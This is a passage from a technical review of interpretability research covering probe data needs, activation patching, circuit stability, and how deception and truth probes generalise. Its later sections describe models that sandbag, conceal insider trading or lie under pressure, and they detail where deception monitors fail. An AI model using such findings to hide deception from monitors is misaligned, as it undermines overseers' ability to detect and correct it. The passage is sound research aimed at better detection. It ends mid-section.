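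Checkervarty called a learning curve saturated once doubling the data added no more than 0.01 to the AUROC. In Gemma-3-27B, the high-stakes probes saturated at 110 to 170 conversations and the harm probes at 110 to 350. The instruction probes needed 350 or more, and two of the four were still improving at 590. Cutting the training set from 590 to 80 conversations lowered the AUROC by at most 0.024 for the high-stakes probes and by up to 0.208 for the instruction probes. The high-stakes probes also needed less data than the instruction probes in three smaller models, and when trained on real conversations.

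To compare the curves, Checkervarty fitted each with

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

where A(n) is the AUROC after n training conversations, L the starting level, U the level the curve approaches and k its steepness. The half-gain size m is the number of conversations that gives half of the improvement. The concept and the dataset explained 42% to 45% of the variation in m. The choice of writing model, probed model and prompt together explained less than 10%.

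The instruction concept had six kinds of conversation and the others had four, which is too small a difference to explain the gap. Checkervarty therefore trained separate probes on only the kind being tested, on all kinds mixed, and on all kinds except the one being tested:

| Median result with generated conversations | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, training on the tested kind only | 7 | 7 | 11 |
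| Half-gain size, training on all kinds mixed | 8 | 18 | 117 |
| Share of the improvement that remains without the tested kind | 95% | 90% | 67% |
| AUROC when trained on one kind and tested on the others | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

A probe learns any single kind about equally fast under all three concepts, but the concepts differ in how well that learning transfers between kinds. Training on a high-stakes medical transcript helps a probe recognise a high-stakes chat, but training on an unjustified refusal does little to help it recognise when a document is contradicted. Checkervarty attributes 79% of the gap in half-gain size between instruction and the other two concepts to this lack of transfer, or 66% with real conversations.

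Adding more data of the wrong kind can make probes worse. When the prompt to the writing models did not describe the kinds, the AUROC of instruction probes trained on Llama's conversations fell from 0.778 with 80 conversations to 0.712 with 590.

The experiment covered only three concepts, and for a third of the curves the uncertainty in m spans more than a factor of ten. It also used real labelled conversations, between 290 and 1,908 per concept, to decide when to stop training, so someone with only synthetic data may need more of it. A half-gain size of 7 to 11 conversations gives only half of the improvement. If the steepness k is 1, reaching 90% takes nine times the half-gain size, or about 100 conversations for a single instruction kind.

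Other researchers have reported needing far fewer prompts. Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that truthfulness probes trained on ten samples per dataset were as accurate as those trained on 800. In the same year, MacDiarmid and colleagues used a probe made from a single pair of prompts to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model. Both results are consistent with Checkervarty's. Liu and colleagues took ten samples from each of many datasets, and their probes kept improving as they added datasets, so they had the breadth that instruction probes need. One pair can be enough if the property affects the activations far more than any other difference between the two prompts. Checking this requires a varied test set in addition to the pair, and that test set has to be as large as any other.

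### Choosing the numbers before running anything

Suppose that the quantity of interest is the average drop in a probe's score when "true" becomes "false", over T templates, W word sets and r prefixes for each combination. If templates and words do not interact, the variance of the average is

σ_T²/T + σ_W²/W + σ_P²/(T · W · r)

where σ_T, σ_W and σ_P are the standard deviations of the drop between templates, word sets and prefixes. Sharing prefixes within pairs reduces σ_P, and adding prefixes shrinks only the last term. The smallest effect that a one-sided 5% test detects 80% of the time is about 2.49 times the square root of this variance, or somewhat more when there are few groups. With σ_T = 0.6, σ_W = 0.8 and σ_P = 1, four possible designs compare as follows:

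| Templates | Word sets | Prefixes per combination | Pairs | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 24 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 6 | 20 | 480 | 1.11 |
| 8 | 12 | 1 | 96 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 15 | 1 | 120 | 0.77 |

Using twenty times as many prefixes improves the first design by 8%. Doubling both the templates and the word sets improves it by 32% and requires a fifth as many pairs as adding the prefixes.

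The planning can go in this order:

1. **Decide what the claim should cover.** If it is about words for "true" and "false" in general, the word sets are a sample and their variation counts. If it is only about the six pairs in the list, σ_W drops out, but the write-up may not then speak of other words.
2. **Choose the smallest effect that would matter,** for example a quarter of the gap between the two classes in training. Miller's version of the calculation shows how quickly small effects become expensive: in a typical case, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points between two models takes about 970 independent questions.
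3. **Run a pilot to estimate the standard deviations.** Qiu recommends several prompts from each of at least 15 sources. With only six, predictions of the spread were sometimes 38% too low. No template or word from the pilot should appear in the final test.
4. **Compare designs with the formula,** and add templates and word sets before prefixes. One prefix per combination may do, though a few more will reveal whether the effect changes with context. Repeating an identical prompt adds nothing when the data are activations. When the test is on the model's answers, Miller advises using the probabilities of the answer tokens, which removes the noise from sampling.
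5. **Check the number of held-out groups.** Five is the minimum for a sign test at one layer and ten for a search over 40 layers with Bonferroni. Fifteen allow three exceptions at a single layer. The running example holds out two word sets, so a sign test across them cannot give a p-value below 0.25, however many prompts they produce. Rotating the held-out sets raises the number to six.
6. **Set the size of the training set separately.** Write down the K kinds of prompt that the property covers, make a few dozen of each, and measure the average AUROC T of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. Checkervarty's rule multiplies the half-gain size for one kind by 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T). For four kinds and a T of 0.75, the factor is 2.5. On real conversations, the rule was within a factor of two for 12 of 14 datasets.
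7. **Simulate the whole analysis.** Generate artificial scores with the pilot's standard deviations and no effect, and run the planned test on them a thousand times. If more than about 5% of the runs are significant, the test is probably treating related prompts as independent. Then add the smallest effect that matters and check that about 80% of the runs detect it.
8. **Fix the numbers.** Adding prompts until the result becomes significant is another form of multiple testing.

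For the running example, this suggests about eight templates and 15 word sets, or 480 prompts with both labels and both distractors. Eight templates are easy to write, but English may not have 15 clean pairs of words for "true" and "false". If it doesn't, the claim must be limited to the pairs that exist.

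## Testing whether the model uses the representation

A probe can pass on 15 held-out word pairs even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. Activation patching can test whether the model uses it, and minimal pairs suit this method because activations from each prompt can replace those in the other.

### The second prompt decides the question

A model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" has to represent several things at once, including the landmark, the language and the fact that the sentence asks for a location. *How to use and interpret activation patching* shows how the choice of the other prompt isolates one of them:

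| Pair of prompts | What differs | Answers to compare | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Colosseum is in" / "The Louvre is in" | Landmark | Rome, Paris | Where the model identifies the landmark and recalls its location |
| "The Colosseum is in" / "Il Colosseo è dentro" | Language | Rome, Roma | Where the model stores the language of the prompt |
| "The Colosseum is in the city of" / "The Colosseum is in the country of" | Requested attribute | Rome, Italy | Where the model determines which fact to recall |

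Patching can't find anything that the two prompts share. Suppose one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden. Components that detect "this is a political leader" or "the answer is a country" have the same activations in both runs, so copying those activations changes nothing, even if the components are essential to the answer.

The answers must also differ, or the researcher has no change to measure. In the running example, suppose the question "Does that sentence contain a word that means *false*?" follows the sentence about the card and the sign. Changing "true" to "false" changes the correct answer, so patching can trace the label. The answer stays "no" when "banana" is changed to "shed", so the researcher would have to ask whether the sentence names a fruit to trace the distractor.

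The same guide recommends narrow pairs for exploration, because they show what each component tracks. To confirm that a list of components is complete, it recommends a wide range of prompts that vary everything in the hypothesis. The researcher then replaces the activations of every component not on the list and checks that the behaviour remains.

### Patching in both directions

The Colosseum prompt is the clean prompt, and the Louvre prompt is the corrupted one. Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to test whether that activation is enough to restore the answer "Rome". Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to test whether the model needs the clean activation to answer "Rome".

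The usual measure is a difference in logits, the scores that a model computes for each token before turning them into probabilities. Let L be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Suppose L is 4 in the clean run, which makes "Rome" about 55 times as likely as "Paris" (e⁴), and −2 in the corrupted run. If denoising one component raises L from −2 to 2.5, the share of the difference it recovers is

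(L_patched − L_corrupted) / (L_clean − L_corrupted) = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75

Now suppose that noising the same component lowers L only from 4 to 3.4. The share lost is (4 − 3.4)/6 = 0.10. The component restores most of the behaviour when patched in, yet the model barely needs it. This can happen when another component does the same job. The opposite result can happen when two components have to work together:

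| Arrangement | Denoising A alone | Noising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| The output needs both A and B | No effect | Breaks the behaviour |
| Either A or B is enough | Restores the behaviour | No effect |

A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss components that the model uses. Some models also have backup components that become active when the usual ones fail. In one case, the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so noising a component showed only about 30% of its normal contribution.

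A strong denoising effect at a late layer shows that the necessary information has reached that layer, but not where the model computed it. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an attention head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a later neuron that combines the two words. Denoising the neuron restores the answer completely, because its clean activation already reflects the head's output. Denoising the head alone does nothing if "Peace" is corrupted too.

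### Testing a direction: CausalGym

Patching a whole activation transfers everything that differs between the prompts. To test one direction, a researcher can swap only the part of the activation that lies along it. If x_b is the original activation, x_s is the one from the other prompt and a is a direction of length 1, the new activation is

x_b + [(x_s − x_b) · a] a

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) used this operation to compare methods for finding directions. It adapted 29 tasks, nearly all from an existing set of grammar tests. Unlike in BLiMP, both members of each pair are grammatical, but they call for different continuations. For example, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are". The distractor "senators" is the same in both.

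Each method got 400 training pairs per task and was tested on 100 others. The score is the change in the log-odds of the two continuations, where 0 means no effect. Arora and colleagues took the best position in each layer and averaged over layers and tasks. In Pythia-6.9B, the largest model in the comparison, the results were:

| Method | Effect on the output | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 9.95 | 2.48 |
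| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Two-cluster k-means | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| First principal component | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts the direction until swapping activations along it makes the model give the other answer. As expected, DAS has the largest effect, since the other methods aren't trained on the effects of interventions. But a method trained this way might be able to make the model produce almost any output. Arora and colleagues therefore adapted Hewitt and Liang's control task to test whether each method could produce arbitrary pairings of inputs and outputs. DAS was good at this too. On the selectivity score, which adjusts for this ability, the linear probe beat DAS in all six models with at least 160 million parameters.

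Linear discriminant analysis multiplies the difference in means by the inverse covariance matrix, the same correction that helped Marks and Tegmark classify statements. Here the correction removed nearly all of the causal effect, so a direction that is better for reading a property can be much worse for changing it. The probe's advantage over the difference in means is less certain, because Marks and Tegmark found the reverse, and because Arora and colleagues reported the better of two probes with different training settings for all but the smallest models.

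### Does the intervention survive new sentences?

CausalGym's test pairs were new, but they came from the same templates as the training pairs. Kumon and Yanaka criticised earlier work, including CausalGym, for not sufficiently checking whether its findings hold outside the training distribution. In their own test with entirely new vocabulary, DAS was the method that overfitted. Selectivity on arbitrary outputs had already suggested that DAS was too flexible, and this test shows that such flexibility can lead to overfitting.

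Plain patching doesn't train a direction, so it can't overfit in this way. The shared components found by patching Pythia 1B include three attention heads, two in layer 7 and one in layer 9, that carry information from words like "who" to the verb. When Kumon and Yanaka amplified the components they had identified, the models became more accurate on separate tests of grammatical judgement. This is stronger evidence than patching alone that the models use these components, because the tests weren't used to find them.

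### Circuits and how to compare them

A circuit is the set of components credited with producing a behaviour. The components can be attention heads and feed-forward layers, single neurons, or the connections between them, called edges. Patching every edge separately is slow, so most automated methods estimate each edge's effect from gradients, average the estimates over a dataset and keep the highest-scoring edges.

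The usual measure of similarity between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two 100-edge circuits that share 72 edges have an index of 72/128, or about 0.56. For two circuits of k edges chosen at random from a model's N edges, the expected index is roughly k/(2N − k). This is 0.003 for circuits with 200 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, but 0.18 for circuits with 47 of its 156 heads and feed-forward layers. Indices for circuits at different levels of detail are therefore not comparable.

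### New samples and new wordings

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measures how much circuits change with the data. It tests GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three standard tasks: subject-verb agreement, completing sentences like "John gave a book to", and naming a later year than the one in the prompt. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model.

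| Condition | What changes | Mean overlap | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Which existing prompts appear, and how often | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | All the prompts, drawn from a similar source | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrases | The wording of the prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

A bootstrap sample has as many prompts as the original set, drawn with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges vary from sample to sample, while the general mechanism is more robust to rewording.

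The three rows of the table probably aren't directly comparable, though. It would be strange if resampling the old prompts changed a circuit more than replacing them all, because for an average, resampling with replacement causes about as much variation as drawing the same number of fresh prompts. The paraphrase condition also left out subject-verb agreement, and the large differences in circuit error suggest that the averages cover different mixtures of cases. The table is good evidence that circuits vary with the sample, but not that paraphrasing is harmless.

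Some of the variation arose before any circuit was selected. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact patching effect across prompts was about half the mean. When the effect was estimated with gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples.

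In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging across prompts. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between groups. The circuits also depended on the template in the other two tasks and in Pythia-160M.

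This is compatible with the 0.799 for paraphrases. An average over many templates can be stable even if it mixes circuits that no single prompt uses together, and the paraphrase condition omitted the task where the near-zero overlap occurred.

Wu and colleagues reduced the sampling variation but not the effect of templates. The standard gradient method moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps and gives every step equal weight. Their version weights each step by how far the activation moves. This made circuits from different samples as similar as before or, often, more similar. They also tried models trained to have few non-zero weights. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in these models, but circuits for different tasks did too, so the overlap is not clear evidence that the models had merged the templates into one mechanism.

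### Analysis choices

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the analysis while keeping the same model, GPT-2 small, and the same task, completing sentences like "John gave a book to". Mahale crossed seven choices, including the scoring method, the type of corruption and the measure of success, using only settings from published implementations. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges.

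A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate and how large the circuit is. Pairs of combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. In the most common statement the early layers dominated, and in the next most common the late layers did.

Mahale compared these results with random circuits of the same sizes. At first the random circuits looked more consistent than the discovered ones, disagreeing only 67.7% of the time. This was an effect of size, because a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every component in GPT-2 small, and all such circuits therefore get the same description. Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones disagreed 27.5% of the time and the random ones 42.3%. The methods do find circuits that are more consistent than random ones, but a comparison that ignores size can hide this.

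Fixing the measure of success lowered the disagreement from 73.2% to 59.4%, more than fixing any other choice. Fixing the prompt variant lowered it only to 72.3%. Fixing the sample of prompts hardly changed it, so more prompts would not have solved this problem. However, the study had only two prompt variants, so it provides little evidence about templates in general.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports a similar dependence on method. The circuits that two scoring methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that one of those methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

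Their results also show that a stable circuit isn't necessarily specific to its task. When the units were whole heads and feed-forward layers, 88.6% of the components in a typical prompt's circuit were common to most prompts. But disabling a task's own circuit hurt performance only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. Most of the shared components were feed-forward layers that every task needs. Circuits of single neurons were specific to their tasks, but only 3.9% of the neurons in a typical prompt's circuit recurred in most prompts. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 across random seeds, but these are also for large units, so they don't conflict with the low overlaps between sets of edges.

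### An unstable method or several mechanisms?

A circuit that changes with the dataset has two possible explanations. The method may be choosing almost arbitrarily among edges that would serve equally well, or the model may do the task differently on different prompts. Low overlap fits both. The explanations make different predictions about what happens when circuits and activations are exchanged between two templates, A and B:

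| Test | Unstable method, shared mechanism | Different mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the search on new prompts from A | Low overlap | High overlap |
| Run A's circuit on prompts from B | It works | It fails |
| Add the edges found only for A to the shared ones | Both templates benefit | Only A benefits |
| Copy an activation from an A prompt into a B prompt | The output follows the A prompt | The output does not follow it |

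Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, varying word frequency instead of templates. Five Pythia models had to continue a repeated sequence, such as "A B C D … A B C" with "D". Each sequence used words from one of four frequency bands. Circuits for different bands had different edges, and in the largest model they overlapped by 0.37. But circuits from two searches within the same band overlapped by only 0.39, so frequency explained little of the difference.

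In the largest model, adding the edges found for only one band to the shared edges raised accuracy almost as much on the other bands (0.73) as on that band (0.76). Copying activations between bands made the output follow the source prompt at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model. However, in the largest model, circuits found on frequent words got only 71.7% on rarer words, while circuits found on rarer words got 92.1% on frequent ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, and the pattern mostly reversed in a second task.

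To check whether these tests could detect different mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. They first disabled components to confirm that six of the models used separate parts for the two rules. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79, circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. Because the tests detected this difference, the result for word frequency is convincing.

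Mahale objects that the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* were not interchangeable, because they succeeded on different prompts. Two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, about what chance would give at their accuracy. But a third of those circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest were right about half the time, so many barely did the task. Chance-level agreement is also weak evidence against a shared mechanism. In the four larger models of Bayat Makou and colleagues, circuits averaged 88% to 96% accuracy, so independent errors would produce agreement of about 79% to 92%, close to the measured 78% to 93%. These circuits, too, may fail on different prompts while relying on the same mechanism.

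*CircuitSteer* (2026) gives another example of different edges with the same effect. On two tasks, the circuits found from two samples of contrasting prompts had overlaps of 0.58 and 0.77, but the directions computed from them had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97.

Models probably use several mechanisms across templates. Wu and colleagues found high overlap within groups of templates, which an unstable method would not produce. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, 2026) also found clusters of prompts, using a method that needs no patching. Attention heads received different signals for identifying the right name in different clusters. Wu and colleagues also describe a case where patching a circuit from one prompt was meant to encourage plural verbs in another, but encouraged singular verbs instead. Because this is one case and not a systematic transfer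 test, the evidence for several mechanisms is weaker than the evidence for a shared mechanism for word frequency.

Someone could run that test on the eight templates suggested for the running example. They would find a circuit for each template on two separate samples of prompts, then run every circuit on every template. Comparing the two circuits for each template would show how much the method's results vary when the template stays the same. If circuits work on their own template and fail on others, an average circuit over all eight would describe none of them well.

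### Certifying a stable circuit

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, wrap an existing discovery method in a voting procedure:

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset at random with probability p.
2. Find a circuit using the remaining prompts.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each edge is selected.
4. Include an edge if it is selected in more than a share τ of the runs, exclude it if it is left out in more than τ, and otherwise abstain. The final circuit contains only the included edges.

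With 99.9% confidence, no included or excluded edge would change status after up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions of prompts, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the ratio is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one edit. Raising p to 0.9 extends the guarantee to five edits, but each search then uses only a tenth of the prompts.

In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched the original method's best accuracy on three tasks with 38% to 75% fewer edges. On a shifted version of the hardest task, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. This suggests that many of the unstable edges were unnecessary, as expected from the results on word frequency.

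The certificate covers only a limited number of edits to the dataset. If a dataset has 50 prompts per template, replacing one template takes 50 edits. Anani and colleagues reached r = 59 on larger datasets, which would cover that change, but the formula then requires deleting at least 98.8% of the prompts in each run. The certificate also applies to only one discovery method with fixed settings. A different measure of success could produce a different circuit with an equally valid certificate, and in Mahale's study the choice of measure mattered far more than the sample of prompts.

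## Whether findings carry over to naturalistic text

A finding can hold for every template in a dataset and still fail on naturalistic text. Much of the evidence comes from research on deception. Developers want probes that detect when a model misleads its users, but they have few natural examples to train them on, so researchers train probes on artificial examples and test them on more realistic ones.

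### One recipe for deception probes, two results

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) uses prompts that tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world. The researchers supply the same reply in both cases, a simple statement such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal". They then train a logistic regression probe on the activations over the reply to tell which instruction came before it. They leave out the last five tokens, where the statement turns out to be true or false. Since the replies are identical, the probe has to rely on how the instruction changed the activations.

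In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, such probes had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on much more realistic responses, including some where the model conceals insider trading and others where it deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities (sandbagging). The probes' training data contained nothing resembling either scenario.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applied the recipe to Gemma 2 9B and got far less consistent results. Five of its ten test datasets came from MASK, a benchmark of prompts that pressure models to lie. The others came from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and from Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of honest and deceptive responses.

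| | Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Natarajan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Gemma 2 9B |
| Test scenarios | Insider trading, role-play, sandbagging | Ten datasets, including role-play, sandbagging and MASK |
| AUROC of the standard probe | 0.96 to 0.999 | 0.374 to 0.984, with a mean of 0.689 |
| AUROC on sandbagging | Above 0.96 | 0.518 |

Both the model and most of the test data changed, so we can't tell from the comparison which change caused the drop. The sandbagging row suggests that the model, or how it responds, matters a good deal, because both studies used the same kind of scenario. Natarajan and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter Llama again, but only to repeat an analysis of which training choices matter, so we still don't know whether the MASK failures would also occur in that model.

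The lowest score, 0.374, came from the part of MASK about well-known facts. The probe ranked lies below honest answers more often than above them, and with about 200 answers this is very unlikely to be chance. In one example, the prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, then asks whether Boeing knew about software faults before the 737 MAX crashes. The probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify a truthful answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. That would explain a score below 0.5, whereas a probe that only detected pressure to mislead would score about 0.5, since both honest and deceptive answers follow such prompts.

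### The wording of the instruction

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 of these probes with different instruction pairs, training facts, layers and choices of tokens to find out what makes them vary. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the training facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

A probe built from a single instruction pair is therefore based on only one wording, and wording is the variation that matters most. Adding a thousand more facts to the dataset would only make the probe's direction more precise for that wording.

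However, the percentages depend on how widely each choice varied. The instructions ranged from telling white lies that spare someone's feelings to making up sources, whereas nearly all the training sets consisted of short factual statements. Given the 2.5%, the choice of facts hardly matters, but replacing the facts with conversations, or with lies the model itself had told, could make a larger difference.

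### Why the best probe after the fact is an upper bound

Natarajan and colleagues also wrote an instruction pair for each of 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and concealment. The mean AUROC rose from 0.689 to 0.797 when they reported the best of the 16 resulting probes for each dataset, but only to 0.721 when they used a single probe for all ten datasets, chosen using 150 held-out answers from three of them.

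The higher figure comes from looking at the test labels, which someone running a monitor does not have. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores also inflates the result. Suppose all 16 probes had a true AUROC of 0.70. On the MASK dataset about well-known facts, each measured AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.036. The highest of 16 independent scores is on average 1.77 standard errors above the true value, so the top probe would score about 0.76. On the smallest of the ten datasets, with 27 honest and 27 deceptive answers, it would score about 0.83. Real probes tested on the same answers make similar errors, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

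Some of the gain is real, since the best probe on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% for a random choice. The researchers then had the model produce each of the 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe beat the standard one for 12 kinds and was among the top three probes for eight, compared with three expected by chance. Because the model was explicitly told how to deceive, these test responses are closer to the training data than to deception in real use.

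Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them and build a probe for each. This is sensible if the kind is known in advance, but less useful for detecting deception that nobody anticipated.

### Does it help to train on the model's own lies?

The whale sentences are off-policy, meaning someone else wrote them and fed them to the model. A monitor usually has to judge on-policy responses, which the model generated itself. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, calls the on-policy setting the most common one for lie detection. The mismatch is an obvious possible cause when a probe fails, since a model that processes a ready-made sentence has not produced a lie.

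In *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2025), Kirch and colleagues trained probes for eight behaviours on responses generated in four ways. The effect of the generation method varied by behaviour, and a change of subject area between training and test usually reduced performance more. Performance dropped most for deception. When on-policy data from the target area is unavailable, they prefer off-policy data from that area to on-policy data from another. However, they did not test minimal contrastive pairs, so their ranking may not hold for the recipe above, where the two replies are identical and only the instruction differs.

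In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found that on-policy training data did not solve the problem. They collected about 200,000 labelled responses from eight model families in 12 settings. To find factual lies, they typically asked a model a question neutrally to record what it "believed", asked again under pressure, and looked for a contradiction. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidate lies. In other settings, models denied abilities they had, gave in to a user's opinion, or invented reasons for an answer they had copied from a hint.

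Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied, instead of fitting linear probes. On kinds of lie included in the training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds, it levelled off between 0.70 and 0.75, hardly better than asking the model without any training, and combining more datasets did not help. A detector trained on false claims of inability about text drawings transferred well to deliberately bad chess, but detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. Hopkins and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that the detectors learned surface features of each setting. Liars' Bench also reports that detectors fail to generalise across kinds of lie.

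These detectors were flexible and fine-tuned, so the simplicity of linear probes does not explain the failure. The lies were also detectable, since Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, scored 0.98 to 0.99 on its own responses with simple prompting.

### A smaller test across datasets

An independent researcher took the insider-trading, role-play and sandbagging responses of the original 70-billion-parameter Llama and fed them to five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Probes trained on one of the three datasets had mean AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out responses from the same dataset, but averaged 0.468 across the 30 tests on the other datasets. In all five models, probes trained on role-play ranked the sandbagging responses mostly in reverse, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273.

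The reversal is hard to interpret because the role-play data is free dialogue and the sandbagging data is multiple choice. In a follow-up on Llama-3.2-3B, the researcher replaced every sandbagging response with one fixed sentence that gave the same answer. This raised the AUROC from 0.221 to 0.428 when the probe averaged activations over the whole response, but lowered it from 0.577 to 0.385 when the probe averaged only the last four tokens. Reports of this kind of transfer result should therefore state which tokens the probe averaged over.

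In the sandbagging data, the topic of a question is also a strong cue to deception. Most of the deceptive answers are to questions about hazardous knowledge, and most of the honest ones are to general-knowledge questions. Across 912 responses, knowing only which question set an item came from gives an AUROC of 0.946, so a probe trained on this dataset could succeed without detecting deception. The probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues could not have learned this cue from facts about whales, but a probe that happens to react to hazardous topics would still score well here. The high sandbagging result is therefore weaker evidence of deception detection than it appears.

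### Truth probes in conversations

Detecting truth should be easier, because a statement's truth doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, but truth probes still work less well when the statement's position changes. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, trained probes on single true and false statements in two models with 8 billion parameters, then put the same statements into an assistant's replies in short conversations. The probes worked well when the statement came at the end, but poorly when small talk followed it. Training on one of the short conversation formats did not fix this.

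The researchers always read the activation at the last token, so the model had to carry the information past the small talk. Adding a fixed closing phrase that asked the model to consider truth and lies in the conversation made the probes much more accurate. A closing phrase about counting letters also helped, though less, so part of the benefit must come from ending every prompt the same way. Adding a closing phrase slightly reduced accuracy on the short conversations.

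Ichmoukhamedov and Martens subtracted the average activation for each format and topic before fitting and testing. A monitor that processes a single conversation has no such average to subtract. Their results therefore show whether the direction carries over, but not whether a fixed threshold would.

### Truth probes on unfamiliar wording

When a probe fails on new text, the model may not represent the property there, or it may represent it differently. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, separated these possibilities by training a new probe for every change they made to the text. If the new probe also fails, the failure is not due to the old probe's training data.

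One study altered true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order ("Much to learn, you still have"), negation and translation into French or Spanish. It measured how unfamiliar the altered text was by its perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probabilities to the text's tokens. On simple statements in their original form, probes of Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs of at least 0.96. AUROC fell as perplexity rose, to varying degrees across ten models. The same pattern appeared when the model was asked whether the statement was true, and when the test was restricted to exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

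Translation lowered the AUROC more than expected from its effect on perplexity. Negation had no effect on the retrained nonlinear probe, which supports the view that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann reported on negated sentences came from the trained probe.

Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of truth depend on a superficial resemblance to their training data. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because typos can garble a name that the model needs to recognise, and the resulting drop in probe performance then reflects missing information in the text rather than a fragile representation. The researchers also acknowledge that few users write with heavy punctuation noise. The finding still matters for minimal datasets, because the wording of their short, clean sentences is about as favourable to a probe as it can be.

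### Where transfer has worked

The high-stakes probes that beat a word-frequency classifier are one example of successful transfer. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* describes how they were trained on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested on six outside datasets, including medical transcripts and mental-health posts. The best design had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development splits.

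When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o for high- and low-stakes training examples, it relied on a few words that revealed the label. They therefore had it invent situations first, then write messages for each in varying tones, lengths, languages and styles. They then removed examples that a word-count classifier could label from words like "minor" or "trivial".

The result is less impressive for practical use because GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and the researchers discarded the ambiguous cases, which real traffic contains. In addition, at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones. If one conversation in a hundred is high-stakes, about 70% of the probe's alarms would be false. That is tolerable for a first filter that passes cases to a check that takes more compute, which is the use the researchers propose.

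Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their training data combined ordinary user traffic, attacks labelled by security experts, and harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how a famous breach worked. They tested on different kinds of data from those they trained on, including traffic from another Google product and prompts of around 900,000 tokens. The table gives the share of attacks that each method missed:

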